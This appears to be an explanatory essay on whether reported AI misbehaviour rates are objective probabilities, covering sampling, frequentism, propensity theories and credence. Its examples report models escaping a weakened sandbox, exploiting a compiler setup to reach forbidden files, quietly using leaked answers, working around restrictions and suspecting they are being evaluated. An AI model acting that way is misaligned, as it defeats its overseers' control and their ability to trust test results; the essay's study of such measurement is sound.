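# Objective probabilities for repeated trials of AI system behaviour

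## What a probability of AI misbehaviour refers to

An objective probability is one whose value does not depend on what anyone believes or knows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) includes the standard example that a radium atom has a probability of roughly 0.0004 of decaying within a year. Presumably that probability would be the same if nobody had ever discovered radium. AI developers and outside testers publish numbers of a similar form, such as the percentage of cases in which a model deceives its user or gets around a restriction. It is not obvious that these percentages are facts about the world in the way the radium figure is. Part of the difficulty is philosophical, but part is simply that a percentage of cases means little until someone has defined what counts as a case.

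One figure from November 2026 comes from Anthropic's tests of its model Claude Mythos 5.2 in more than 1,800 scenarios. The tests ran in a sandbox (a closed-off computer environment) that Anthropic had deliberately weakened, and most of the scenarios could be solved only by escaping. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of all the scenarios (between 55 and 60), compared with 21% for an earlier version, Mythos 5.1. The article does not name the judge (the person or program that decided whether a run counted as misbehaviour) or give the number of runs per scenario.

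On one reading, 3.1% is the probability that Mythos 5.2 goes outside the sandbox when run once on a scenario picked at random from Anthropic's list. It is not the probability of an escape during ordinary work, since ordinary work seldom requires one. There are other readings in between, such as the probability for impossible tasks in general, or for one particular scenario run repeatedly. These probabilities could be very different.

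### How a language model produces a response

Mathematically, a language model is a probability distribution that one can sample from. Dobriban (2025), in *Statistical Methods in Generative AI*, writes this as Y ~ p̂(· | x), where Y is an output sampled from the model p̂ given an input x, such as a typed question.

The system draws a response one token at a time. A token is a short group of letters ("encoded" might become "en", "code" and "d"). Training produces a very large set of numbers, called weights, which stay fixed while the model answers. Software splits the prompt into tokens, and the network uses the weights and these tokens to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. A program called the sampler picks one token and adds it to the text. The calculation repeats with the longer text until the response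 ends.

The temperature setting controls how evenly probability is spread across the candidate tokens. If token i has score zᵢ and the temperature is T, the token's probability is exp(zᵢ/T) divided by the sum of exp(zⱼ/T) over all tokens j. Suppose there are three candidates, with scores 3, 2 and 0. At temperature 1 their probabilities are about 70.5%, 26% and 3.5%. At temperature 0.5 the last one drops to 0.2%, and at temperature 2 it rises to 12%. So with the same weights and prompt, a change in temperature can make a token that leads to misbehaviour about fifty times more probable. At temperature zero the sampler always takes the highest-scoring token, so the procedure is deterministic.

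At any other temperature, the sampler uses a pseudo-random number generator. It divides the range from 0 to 1 into one interval per token, each as long as that token's probability, then draws a number in that range and chooses the token whose interval contains it. With the three tokens above at temperature 1, a draw of 0.40 selects the first and a draw of 0.98 the third. A number called the seed determines the generator's sequence, so using the same seed and keeping everything else constant should produce the same response.

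Multiplying the probabilities of the successive tokens gives the probability of a complete response y to a prompt x, written p̂(y | x). Now suppose that a judge sorts every possible response to x into acceptable and misbehaving. The probability of misbehaviour on that prompt is

P(misbehaviour | x) = the sum of p̂(y | x) over all misbehaving responses y.

Nobody can compute this sum exactly, because there are far too many possible responses. The weights, the prompt, the sampler's settings and the judge's criterion still give it a definite value, whether or not anyone estimates it. (If the judge is itself a language model and may rule differently on the same response, each term must also be multiplied by the probability that the judge rules against that response.) Outsiders can mostly use the most powerful models only as what Dobriban calls black boxes, sending an input and seeing an output.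 In practice, people estimate the sum by drawing many responses and calculating the fraction that the judge rules against.

The sampler's randomness need not make a model's behaviour vary. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes instructing models to take a particular action 1% of the time, such as using a variable named "foo" in a coding task. Anthropic drew 4,000 samples in each of several settings. Where the prompt contained a random identifier, Mythos 5.1 took the action at a rate above zero but below the 1% target. In three settings where the model had to find randomness for itself, it never took the action, although a true probability of 1% per sample would have produced about 40 occurrences in each. The probability of the behaviour was therefore quite different from the 1% in the instruction, and only counting occurrences revealed it.

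### What an agent's trial adds

An agent is a language model that can act through software, for example by running commands, searching files, sending messages or booking flights. The surrounding software, which Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls the agent harness, passes the model's output to a tool and returns the tool's result to the model, often over many rounds. A mistake in an early round can carry over into later ones. Anthropic points out that evaluators who test an agent are testing the model and the harness together.

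The formula for a single response covers only one step of a run. After each action, the environment changes and the next prompt includes the tool's output. The probability of misbehaviour over the whole run therefore depends on the model's choices and on features of the environment, such as whether a file contains a password, whether a website is down, and how a simulated user replies.

During testing of Fable 5.1, an outside partner placed the model in a sandbox from which it could submit code to an external compiler. Anthropic reports that in one of thousands of trials, Fable 5.1 ran code that exploited a weakness in this setup and retrieved files it should not have been able to reach. The partner fixed the weakness before running another model, Opus 5, so Anthropic has no evidence of what Opus 5 would have done in the original conditions. Even if the task was the same, runs before and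 after the fix are different trials, with different probabilities of that kind of escape.

### Trials, frequencies and probabilities

A trial is one run of a specified procedure that ends in an outcome, such as one response to one prompt or one attempt by an agent at a task. The trial description states what stays fixed from trial to trial, what may vary, and how it varies. For the sandbox test, it would have to cover the weights, the temperature, the harness, the list of scenarios and how they are chosen, the judge, and the safeguards, which can affect which model responds. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 share one underlying model, but Help Net Security reports that when Fable's filters block a cybersecurity request, an older model called Opus 4.8 responds instead. A misbehaviour rate for Fable as customers use it is therefore partly a rate for Opus 4.8.

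A published rate may even cover versions of a model with different weights. Anthropic had Opus 4.8 examine episodes from the training of Mythos 5.1 for cases in which the model sought answers outside the task's materials and training rewarded it for doing so. In a large family of coding environments, the rate was about 0.06% of episodes. The episodes examined came from every step of training, as the weights changed, so 0.06% is an average over many versions of the model and may differ from the rate for the released version.

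A trial's outcome is its end result. Anthropic's engineers use the word more narrowly, for the final state of the environment, because an agent may write that it has booked a flight when the airline's database contains no reservation. A judge who reads only the agent's messages and a judge who checks the database will count different trials as failures. The count in the cheating study also depended on the definition of the outcome. Opus 4.8 flagged attempts to cheat, whether or not they were rewarded, in roughly 20% of Mythos 5.1's episodes on environments shared with recent models.

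The relative frequency of an outcome is the share of trials in a series that end in that outcome. It describes a finished series, and anyone who accepts the judge's decisions can check it by counting. A credence is a person's degree of belief, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. For example, a safety engineer who says "I'd put 5% on this model leaking a password next month" is reporting a credence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes credence from a physical concept of probability, which applies to systems in the world regardless of what anyone thinks, and from a concept of how strongly evidence supports a claim. People who treat a misbehaviour rate as a property of the AI system need the physical concept.

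All three kinds of number can obey the same mathematics. The mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov published the standard axioms in 1933. Put simply, they require that no probability is less than 0 and that the probability of at least one of the possible outcomes occurring is 1. They also require that if two outcomes cannot both occur, the probability that one or the other does is the sum of their probabilities. It follows, for example, that a model that misbehaves with probability 1% behaves acceptably with probability 99%.

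The conditional probability of A given B is the probability that both occur divided by the probability of B. When reading system cards, it matters whether a reported rate is conditional. Anthropic gave its models coding tasks whose solutions were in the files, and plotted both how often a model found the answer and used it without telling the user, and how often it did so among the runs in which it had found the answer. If a model found the answer in 80% of runs and used it without telling the user in three quarters of those, the first rate would be 60% and the second 75%. Anthropic's sentence giving 70.1% for Mythos 5.1 does not specify which rate it reports.

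The axioms assign 1 to certainty and 0 to the impossible, but they supply no other starting values. They also fit quantities that have nothing to do with chance, such as shares of a total length or mass. *The origins and legacy of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe* (2018) therefore says that we may study any formalism we like, but may call it probability only if we can explain how it relates to the empirical phenomena that probability theory has traditionally dealt with.

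The law of large numbers might seem to explain how probabilities relate to observed frequencies. Suppose that each of n trials has the same probability p of misbehaviour, and that the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the probabilities for the others. Then, for any margin ε > 0, the probability that the relative frequency of misbehaviour differs from p by more than ε shrinks towards zero as n grows. A single trial has variance p(1 − p), and averaging n independent trials divides that variance by n, so by Chebyshev's inequality the probability of a gap larger than ε is at most p(1 − p)/(nε²). If p is 1% and n is 10,000, the probability that the observed rate falls outside the range from 0.5% to 1.5% is at most 4%.

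But the law of large numbers assumes that each trial already has a probability p. Given that assumption, it implies how frequencies will probably behave, which is itself a statement about probability. The law does not turn a count into an objective probability, and it cannot show that one existed.

A steady frequency also doesn't show that every trial had the same p. If the trials are independent but their probabilities differ, the relative frequency settles near the average of those probabilities. Suppose Anthropic ran 1,800 sandbox scenarios once each and got 56 escapes. Mythos 5.2 may have had a 3.1% probability of escaping in every scenario, or it may have been certain to escape in 56 of them and certain not to in the rest. The count is consistent with both, but running every scenario again would distinguish them. If escape was certain in 56 scenarios, the model would escape in the same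 56 again, whereas with a uniform 3.1% it would be expected to escape in only one or two of them.

### Three questions about a reported rate

It helps to keep apart three things that one might ask about a figure such as 3.1%:

1. Is there an objective probability, or only somebody's credence?
2. Which trial does the probability belong to?
3. How good is the estimate?

Philosophers disagree about whether a frequency or a physical tendency would make a statement of objective probability true, and whether such a probability exists depends on the answer. Evaluators can do much of their work without settling this, but they need to specify which trial they mean. One of Anthropic's automated classifiers flags training episodes in which a model uses or looks for credentials it should not have. It flagged no Mythos 5.1 episodes in a fixed set of older environments, but it flagged 0.43% of episodes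 across the model's full training mix, which included newer environments. Both figures are correct, and they do not conflict because they cover different sets of environments. Anthropic also runs a behavioural audit of about 4,100 simulated investigations, in which one model probes another and a judge model scores the results. It acknowledges that the absolute scores partly reflect the mix of scenarios and considers them useful mainly for comparing models.

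Statisticians call the exact quantity that a measured rate should estimate the estimand, and it has to be specified before it can be estimated. After that, more trials reduce the error due to chance, and confidence bounds express how much of it remains. Mythos 5.1 and several other models showed no statistically significant differences on the leaked-answer test, which Anthropic attributed to the small sample. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic says the frequency estimates attached to its case studies of misbehaviour give only a "rough ballpark".

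A large sample does not, however, correct for a mismatch between the trials that were run and the trials of interest. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion that they were being evaluated more often than any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. If a model behaves differently when its circumstances look like a test, running ten times as many tests will give a more precise estimate of how it behaves in tests, but will not show how it behaves in real use.

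### Levels of trial

Much of the confusion about which trial a rate belongs to is about how large the trial is. The same system takes part in trials at several levels, and more can vary at each higher level.

| Level | One trial | What may vary between trials |
|---|---|---|
| Token | One draw of the next token after a given text | The sampler's draw |
| Response | One complete response to a given prompt | All the draws in the response |
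| Conversation or agent's run | One whole exchange or task | Also the user's replies, tool results and environment |
| Period of deployment | For example, one month of use by all customers | Also who uses the system, how much and for what |
| Training run | Training one model and observing its behaviour | Also the weights themselves |

The probability that a model misbehaves in a single completion (one stretch of model output) can be tiny while the probability that it misbehaves at least once in many completions is close to 1. Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Fable 5.1 and its test transcripts, and found the model working around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions. If the true rate were a tenth of that, 1 in 100,000, and the completions were independent, a million completions would contain ten instances on average, and the probability of at least one would be above 99.99%.

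Estimating how often a training process produces a model that breaks out of sandboxes is harder, because it requires training the model again. Everyone who uses Mythos 5.2 samples from the same weights, so even a million of its responses amount to a single trial of the process that produced it.

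## Frequency and propensity accounts of objective probability

Suppose an evaluator runs a model 1,000 times on one prompt and the judge rules against 12 of the responses. The relative frequency of misbehaviour in this batch is 1.2%, but philosophers and statisticians disagree about what, if anything, could make it true that the model has a certain probability of misbehaving on this prompt. Frequentists think that probabilities are frequencies of some kind. Propensity theorists think that a probability is a tendency of the physical set-up that produces the responses. Others deny that objective probabilities exist and hold that every probability is somebody's credence.

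### Frequencies in a finite batch

On the simplest account, the probability is just the observed share. The logician John Venn wrote in 1876, about the proportions of boys and girls among births, that probability "is nothing but that proportion". In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Alan Hájek calls this view finite frequentism. It defines an event's probability as how often the event actually happened in a finite reference class (the group of cases in which one counts the event). In the example, the probability of misbehaviour is exactly 1.2%. Anyone can find it by counting, without having to believe in anything beyond the 1,000 responses.

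Hájek objects that finite frequentism ties probability to frequency too tightly. People normally allow that a fair coin can land heads nine times out of ten, but if those ten tosses are all there are, a finite frequentist must say that the coin's probability of heads is 90%. An evaluator's count could never be misleading either. If a model misbehaved with probability 1% and the runs were independent, a batch of 1,000 would contain exactly ten misbehaviours only about one time in eight. The rest of the time, a finite frequentist would have to report a different probability for the same model, prompt and settings. A statistician could not call an observed rate of 1.2% an overestimate, because there would be no separate true probability to compare it with.

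If probability is defined as the frequency in actual runs, a model that is never run on a prompt has no probability of misbehaving on it, although, as Hájek remarks, a coin that nobody measures still has a diameter. With only one run, the probability must be 0 or 1, and with 1,000 runs it must be a multiple of 0.1%, so a probability of 1 in 100,000 is impossible. If the whole batch counts as a single trial, the exact series of results that occurred has probability 1.

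The definition also yields probabilities where there seem to be none. Hájek considers a class made up of himself, the Eiffel Tower, a sandcastle in Santa Monica and Mount Everest. Two of the four are under seven feet tall, but it would be odd to conclude that he has a 50% probability of being under seven feet. Similarly, pooling a chess program's moves with a chatbot's medical advice would give a correct percentage of bad outputs, but that percentage would not be either system's probability of producing one.

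### Infinite sequences

Some frequentists replaced the actual batch with an infinite series of trials. They defined the probability of A as the limit of n(A)/n as n goes to infinity, where n(A) is the number of times A occurs in the first n trials. The mathematician Richard von Mises required the series, which he called a collective, to satisfy two axioms. The axiom of convergence is that the relative frequency of each outcome has a limit. The axiom of randomness is that this limit stays the same in any infinite subsequence selected by a place selection, a rule that decides whether to include a trial using only the results of earlier trials.

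In effect, the second axiom rules out successful gambling systems. Suppose a model alternated between acceptable and misbehaving responses. The frequency of misbehaviour would converge to 50%, but someone who selected only the trials immediately after an acceptable response would find misbehaviour every time. The series is therefore not a collective, and von Mises would not have assigned misbehaviour a probability in it. Popper (1996), in *Realism and the Aim of Science*, credits the mathematicians Abraham Wald and Alonzo Church with proving that axioms of roughly this strength are consistent. Church did so by restricting the rules for selecting trials to those a mechanical procedure could carry out.

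A von Mises frequentist can say that 12 out of 1,000 was a misleading start to an infinite series. But any finite start is compatible with any limit. If the model misbehaved in all of its first million responses, the limit could still be zero, so strictly speaking no test could count against a claim about the limit. Developers also retire models and computers wear out, so the infinite series has to be hypothetical, and the probability becomes the frequency that would have resulted if the runs had gone on for ever.

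The philosopher Richard Jeffrey argued that if a coin toss is really a matter of chance, there is no fact about how an extra toss would have landed. It is then hard to see how there could be a fact about the frequency of heads in infinitely many extra tosses. A frequentist may reply that a whole can be predictable when its parts are not. For example, nobody knows who would win if a close election were held again, but it would be someone on the ballot. Eagle (2004), in *Twenty-One Arguments Against Propensity Analyses of Probability*, answers that the frequency over the whole sequence is not fixed either. A fair coin could land heads for ever. It could also give one head, one tail, two heads, two tails, four heads, four tails and so on, and the frequency of heads would then keep moving between a half and about two thirds without reaching a limit.

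Another difficulty is that the limiting frequency in an infinite series can depend on the order of the trials. The limiting frequency of even numbers among the positive integers is a half in the usual order, but a quarter if they are listed as 1, 3, 5, 2, 7, 9, 11, 4 and so on. Evaluators often start many runs at once on different machines, so the runs may finish in a different order from the one in which they started. This does not affect the count in a finite batch, but for an infinite series it is not clear why one order should give the real probability.

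Limiting frequencies can also violate one of Kolmogorov's axioms, which extends the addition rule to infinitely many outcomes. In an infinite series where no result ever recurs, each result has a limiting frequency of 0, but together the results have a limiting frequency of 1.

Von Mises accepted that his theory did not apply to single cases, writing that the phrase "probability of death", applied to one person, "has no meaning at all for us". Hájek points out that by this standard it has no meaning for a million people either, since a million is finite. Nor would probability have meaning for a model's next response, or for all the responses it will ever produce. Von Mises used collectives as idealisations to explain why frequencies in long actual series are so stable. It is doubtful that a series nobody produces could explain this stability, and more natural to look for the explanation in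 whatever produces the actual series.

### Popper's two dice

The philosopher Karl Popper was a frequentist for many years before he turned to propensities, largely to make sense of quantum mechanics, in which physicists give probabilities to single events such as the decay of one atom. He thought the usual complaints about infinite series could mostly be answered, but he put forward a much simpler objection to frequentism that he considered decisive. Suppose long experiments have shown that a loaded die lands on six about a quarter of the time, and someone mixes two or three throws of a fair die into a very long series of throws of the loaded one. The probability of a six on any throw of the fair die is clearly 1/6. Yet that throw belongs to a series in which the frequency of sixes is 1/4, since two or three throws cannot noticeably change it.

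Popper says he would once have answered that the fair throws also belong to a different series, consisting of throws with a fair die, in which the frequency of sixes is 1/6. But if there are only three such throws, the frequency of sixes can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so the frequentist has to include throws that nobody made. To specify which imaginary throws count, the frequentist must describe them as throws of this die, made in this way. The physical conditions then determine the probability, which the imaginary series only illustrates.

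Popper concluded that a probability belongs to the conditions that generate the outcomes. As Eagle notes, this change looks insignificant because frequentists already preferred series produced by repeating an experiment. But they treated this as a practical rule for choosing a series, whereas Popper made it part of what a probability is.

A log of AI outputs can be just like Popper's series. Suppose it contains 100,000 responses, all from one model except three from a fallback model that answered when a filter blocked a request. The overall misbehaviour rate is almost no guide to the probability of misbehaviour in those three. Estimating that probability requires knowing which model produced them and under what conditions.

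The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce had a similar idea in 1910, when he wrote that a die has a "would-be", comparable to a person's habit. Peirce treated this as a property of the die, whereas Popper attributed it to the whole arrangement for throwing the die. Ian Hacking called such an arrangement a chance set-up, meaning a device or part of the world on which someone could conduct trials, each with exactly one result from a class of possible results. A language model's weights are not a chance set-up by themselves, because a trial also requires a prompt and a sampler. If the possible results are "acceptable" and "misbehaving", the set-up also needs a judge to classify the output.

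The propensity account answers several of the objections to frequentism. A model can have a probability of misbehaving on a prompt nobody has tried, just as a glass can be fragile even if nobody has dropped it. The frequency of misbehaviour in a batch of runs can also differ from the model's actual probability of misbehaving. Popper compared propensities to forces, which physicists cannot observe directly but use to explain the accelerations they observe. Propensities could explain observed frequencies in the same way.

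### Long runs and single cases

Propensity theorists disagree about what a propensity is a tendency to produce. Donald Gillies distinguishes long-run theories from single-case theories. In a long-run theory, propensities belong to repeatable conditions, and are tendencies to produce frequencies close to the probabilities when those conditions recur many times. In a single-case theory, a propensity is a tendency to produce a particular result on a particular occasion. Gillies and Hacking favour long-run theories, as did Popper at first, although he had infinitely long runs in mind. James Fetzer, David Miller, Ronald Giere and the later Popper favour single-case theories.

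A probability means something different in long-run and single-case propensity theories. In a long-run theory, a fair die has an extremely strong tendency to land on three about a sixth of the time over many throws, and 1/6 is the frequency it tends to produce, not the strength of the tendency. In a single-case theory, 1/6 is the strength of the die's weak tendency to land on three on each throw.

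Suppose that an agent has a 1% probability of deleting a user's files when it carries out a certain task. For a long-run theorist, this describes the set-up: if people run the task many times under the same conditions, about one run in a hundred will end with deleted files. A user may adopt 1% as a credence about the next run, but the propensity is not a fact about that run in particular. If the agent is halfway through a long task, in a state that may never recur, someone has to decide which repeatable conditions that state is an instance of before anyone can give a probability.

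Single-case theorists hold that the next action has its own probability, which depends on what Popper later called "the whole physical situation". That would include the conversation so far, the latest tool output and perhaps the state of the machine. If it also includes the random seed, the probability may be 0 or 1, depending on whether the process is deterministic. Two runs that an evaluator counts as repeats might have probabilities of 0.1% and 30% for the same action, and the measured rate would estimate an average over such runs.

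A user about to press a button would most like to know the single-case probability, the probability of an outcome on that particular trial. This is hard to test because nobody can repeat the whole situation. Gillies calls claims about single-case probabilities "metaphysical rather than scientific". Colin Howson, a philosopher of statistics, objected that learning about one trial from others requires ignoring some details and holding others fixed, and that a theory that makes every detail part of the case gives no guidance on which details to ignore.

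The best reply is that successive trials only need to be alike in the respects that affect the outcome. That they are alike in those respects is a further hypothesis, which could be wrong, but experimenters make such hypotheses all the time. AI evaluators are in a better position than most to make them, because they can copy the weights, prompt and settings exactly, while someone tossing a coin can't repeat the movement of their thumb nearly so well.

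### Humphreys' paradox

In 1985 the philosopher Paul Humphreys argued that propensities cannot be probabilities at all. Causes come before their effects, so a causal tendency should point forwards in time, but conditional probabilities can point either way. Suppose a service sends 90% of requests to model A, which misbehaves with probability 1%, and 10% to model B, which misbehaves with probability 5%. Out of 1,000 requests, one would expect about 9 misbehaving responses from A and 5 from B. Bayes' theorem, which reverses conditional probabilities, gives

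P(B | misbehaviour) = (0.05 × 0.10) / (0.05 × 0.10 + 0.01 × 0.90) = 0.005 / 0.014 ≈ 36%.

B has a 5% propensity to misbehave when given a request, but the 36% makes no sense as a propensity, because a misbehaving response has no tendency to have come from B. Once the response exists, either B or A has written it, so one might say that the propensity is now 1 or 0. One might instead say that the propensity for routing to B is still 10%, because a later event cannot affect how the service routed the request. Neither answer matches the 36% that the mathematics requires.

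Fetzer and Donald Nute replied by replacing the standard axioms with a "probabilistic causal calculus" for propensities. Other propensity theorists take every propensity to belong to the whole system at the start. Before a request arrives, the service has a 0.5% propensity to route it to B and get misbehaviour, and a 1.4% propensity to get misbehaviour from either model. On this view, the 36% is the ratio of these two propensities and is not itself a tendency of anything. Eagle objects that this does little more than redescribe the probability calculus, and that it does not help those who want each conditional probability to measure how strongly one event tends to cause another.

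Hájek (2023), in *Notes to Interpretations of Probability*, reports Gillies's argument that the paradox does not force anyone to abandon the standard axioms. A long-run theory gives the 36% a clear enough meaning. If the service handles a great many requests under the same conditions, B will have written about 36% of the misbehaving responses, which does not require anything to act backwards in time. The paradox seems to refute the view that every conditional probability is a causal tendency, but it is a much weaker objection to the view that set-ups have propensities from which people can calculate other probabilities.

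### Other objections to propensities

Eagle gives twenty-one arguments against propensity accounts because he thinks no single argument against a philosophical analysis can be decisive. Several concern determinism or the reference class. Another is that propensities explain nothing. Saying that a coin lands heads half the time because it has a propensity to do so seems no better than saying, as a doctor does in Molière's play, that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue". Eagle argues that propensity theorists either assert without evidence that a new kind of property exists or merely give probability another name.

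Popper compared propensities to forces, and Giere similarly likened them to physical magnitudes such as electrical charge. The philosopher Christopher Hitchcock finds the analogy with charge misleading, because physicists discovered by experiment that like charges repel, but it is hard to imagine an experiment to find out whether propensities add up as probabilities should. For language models, one can say a good deal about what the propensity consists in, because engineers can inspect the token probabilities and the sampler that draws from them. But one still has to explain why the draw lands in an interval of length 0.01 about 1% of the time.

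Eagle argues against long-run theories that a guaranteed long-run frequency would prevent the trials from being independent, because later runs would have to compensate for too many misbehaviours early on. This is not convincing for infinite series, because the effect of the early excess on the rate shrinks without any compensation. A hundred extra misbehaviours add one percentage point to the rate over 10,000 runs, but only 0.01 points over a million.

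A better argument is that the set-up cannot guarantee the frequency. If the probability of misbehaviour is 1%, a rate far from 1% over many independent runs is very unlikely but possible. The theorist must therefore say that the set-up will *probably* produce a frequency near 1%, which makes the account circular because it uses the concept it was meant to explain. Scientists routinely reject hypotheses that make the observed results extremely improbable, and this works, but it does not remove the circularity.

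A different problem for single-case theories is that two worlds could contain exactly the same events, including the same 12 misbehaviours in 1,000 runs, but differ in their propensities. Eagle concludes that single-case propensities are "radically insensitive to evidence". That seems too strong. If the propensity is 1% on every run and the runs are independent, the probability of exactly 12 misbehaviours is about 9.5%. If the propensity is 10%, that probability is around 1 in 10³⁰. The results therefore favour 1% over 10% enormously, provided that a rational person should not expect events with tiny propensities. Eagle's more serious objection is that nothing about a tendency explains why anyone should base their expectations on it.

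Eagle considers propensity analyses untenable, although he doubts that anyone could consistently accept the premises of all his arguments. He thinks their best defence is to treat propensities as basic, unanalysable causal powers, but he considers the need for this defence reason enough to reject the analyses.

### From chances to credences

In 1980 the philosopher David Lewis stated the connection between chance and expectation as a rule, which he called the Principal Principle. In simplified form it is

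C(A | ch(A) = x) = x.

Here ch(A) is the objective chance of A, and C is the credence of a rational person at the very beginning of enquiry, before any evidence comes in. Someone who learns only that a model has a 1% chance of misbehaving on its next run should have a credence of 1% that it will. Learning some further evidence E makes no difference, as long as E is admissible:

C(A | ch(A) = x and E) = x.

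Roughly, evidence is admissible if it bears on A only by bearing on the chance of A. The results of earlier, independent runs are admissible. They help people estimate the chance, but someone who already knows the chance learns nothing more from them about the next run. A log of the run itself is inadmissible, because someone who reads there that the model deleted the files should be certain that it did, however small the chance was beforehand.

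Details of a particular run can also override a long-run propensity as a guide to credence. Suppose a set-up draws prompts at random from a list, and misbehaviour occurs in 1% of runs. If a user sees that the next prompt contains a password, and knows that most of the misbehaviour occurs on prompts like that, their credence that this run will involve misbehaviour should be higher than 1%. A credence of 1% is appropriate only for someone who knows nothing about the run except that it comes from this set-up.

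Lewis thought that nobody should call a feature of the world "chance" without first showing that knowing about it could constrain rational credence, and it is doubtful that anyone has shown this. *Beyond the Magical Thinking Behind the Principal Principle* (2015) argues that theories based on laws of nature, Bayesian theories and propensity theories have all failed to justify the step from a general probability to a single case. This argument favours frequencies over propensities only if frequentists can do better, and it is not obvious that they can. The fact that 1.2% of runs in a finished batch of 1,000 misbehaved does not logically imply how confident anyone should be that run 1,001 will misbehave.

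Lewis's later theory of chance may have an advantage here. It is a best-system account, in which chances are the probabilities in whichever theory best combines simplicity, informativeness and fit with everything that actually happens. Wolfgang Schwarz has offered a proof of the Principal Principle for accounts of this kind. Carl Hoefer's version allows chances without laws of nature, such as the chance that a train will be on time, and a model's misbehaviour could presumably have a chance in the same sense. Hájek objects that these accounts inherit a weakness of frequentism, because they define chance by the overall pattern of outcomes, and that pattern could itself be a fluke.

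### The case against objective probabilities

The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti declared that probability does not exist, meaning that there are no probabilities apart from people's degrees of belief. The physicist Edwin Jaynes and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky have also argued that probabilities describe states of information. They differ from de Finetti, who allowed reasonable people with the same information to disagree about a probability. Jaynes thought that a given body of information can determine what the probability ought to be.

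Yudkowsky (2017), in *Interpretations of "probability"*, imagines flipping a coin and covering it. The coin has already landed, and no fact about it corresponds to 50%. Someone who says 50% is expressing their ignorance and their willingness to bet at even odds. A friend who has peeked can assign 100% to heads, and neither person is wrong about the coin.

Jaynes extended the argument to coins that nobody has tossed yet. How a coin lands depends on how it leaves the hand, and a skilled person can make it land the same way nearly every time. "The probability of heads" is therefore not a property of the coin. Someone who knew the speed, spin and height of a toss well enough could predict the result, so people assign 50% because they usually don't know these things. Treating one's own uncertainty as a feature of the world is a mistake that Jaynes called the mind projection fallacy.

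People can also use probability theory without objective probabilities. De Finetti and the philosopher Frank Ramsey argued that credences should obey the axioms because otherwise a person will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. For example, an engineer might have 60% credence that a model will leak a password and 60% credence that it won't. The engineer will then consider 60 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if the model leaks the password, and also for a ticket that pays a dollar if it doesn't. Buying both costs $1.20 and returns $1 whether or not the model leaks the password.

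De Finetti could account for learning from frequencies too. He proved that anyone who treats a potentially endless series of trials as exchangeable, meaning that the order of the results doesn't affect their probability, will reason as if the trials shared some unknown probability. An evaluator can therefore run 1,000 tests, report an estimate of about 1.2% and revise it as more results come in, without believing that the model has an objective probability of misbehaving. Objective probability seems unnecessary if the evaluator can do the same calculations without it.

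### The argument from stable frequencies

Objectivists can accept what Yudkowsky says about the covered coin. Once it has landed, its chance of being heads is 0 or 1, and 50% is only a credence. They assign objective probabilities to the outcomes of the tossing procedure, or of the procedure that produces a model's responses, before the outcome occurs.

Defenders of objective probability point out that repeated trials under fixed conditions give stable frequencies whatever anyone believes. Suppose two laboratories, one trusting and one suspicious, each run the same model 100,000 times under the same conditions. If one finds a rate of 1.19% and the other 1.22%, their initial opinions cannot explain the agreement. De Finetti's theorem helps to explain why their credences should end up close together given these results, but not why the results were so similar.

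Popper's example of a loaded die shows how a frequency can be evidence of something physical. If a die lands on six in nearly a quarter of several thousand throws, one suspects that it is loaded, and an X-ray may reveal a piece of lead. Popper treats a probability statement as an ordinary scientific hypothesis. He writes it as p(a, b) = r, which means that outcome a has probability r under experimental conditions b. The frequency of sixes may show that one was wrong about the conditions, but the earlier throws do not become part of the conditions, and a six is more likely because of the lead.

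Jaynes would agree about the lead. He would say that the stable frequency comes from the die's shape and weight and the varied ways people throw it, with no need to add anything called chance. An objectivist can reply that the way throws vary is also a fact about the world and is part of what the probability statement describes. The two sides may then agree about everything that happens and still disagree about whether to use the word "probability" for it. Both can accept what matters for testing an AI system, which is that the rate depends on the system and the conditions of use, and that a tester can be wrong about it.

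Popper also tried to refute the subjective view with the two dice, though he did not think the argument very important. Someone who knows that a series includes a few fair throws, but not which ones they are, would reasonably bet on a six at odds close to 1/4 on every throw, yet would still say that the probability of a six on the fair throws is 1/6. Popper argued that "probability" therefore cannot mean a reasonable betting rate given everything one knows. A subjectivist can readily answer that 1/6 is the credence the person would have on learning that a particular throw was fair.

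The argument from stable frequencies also has a limit, which Popper showed with a game called Red or Blue. A gambler bets on coin tosses on credit, winning or losing a shilling each time. After every toss, an observer records "Red" if the gambler is in debt and "Blue" if not. The two are almost equally probable by symmetry. Yet if the coin is tossed once a second for a year, one colour will more likely than not turn up over five times as often as the other. This happens because each observation depends heavily on the one before, since a gambler deep in debt will stay in debt for a long time.

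Popper was unfair to say that the subjective theory could not cope with the game Red or Blue. A subjectivist who knew the rules would see that the observations were not exchangeable and would not treat them as repeated trials. Popper's distinction between repeating an observation and repeating an experiment is still useful. Repeating Red or Blue means starting again with a gambler who owes nothing. Likewise, if an agent keeps its memory and files for a year, thousands of daily checks on whether it is following its instructions may amount to only one trial.

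## Chance in a deterministic computer

If an evaluator repeats a run exactly, with the same weights, prompt, software and seed, the model should give the same response. This suggests an objection to treating a misbehaviour rate such as 2% as a fact about a model. Given its seed, each run was certain either to end in misbehaviour or not to, so every propensity is 0 or 1. The 2% would then measure only the evaluator's ignorance of which seeds lead to which responses. Pierre-Simon Laplace took this view of probability in general. He wrote in 1814 that the path of a molecule of air is as certain as the orbit of a planet, and that the only difference comes from our ignorance.

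Incompatibilists hold that objective chances in a deterministic world can only be 0 or 1, which compatibilists deny. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chance versus Randomness* describes incompatibilism as very nearly orthodox, although philosophers seldom argue for it and many have recently defended compatibilism.

In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) show why a fixed seed should determine the whole response. If two copies of a model have the same weights, preceding text and random number generator state, they pick the same token, so they still match at the next token and at every one after it. The argument depends on equal inputs always producing equal scores, which is not quite true on a busy server.

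### One run, with and without its seed

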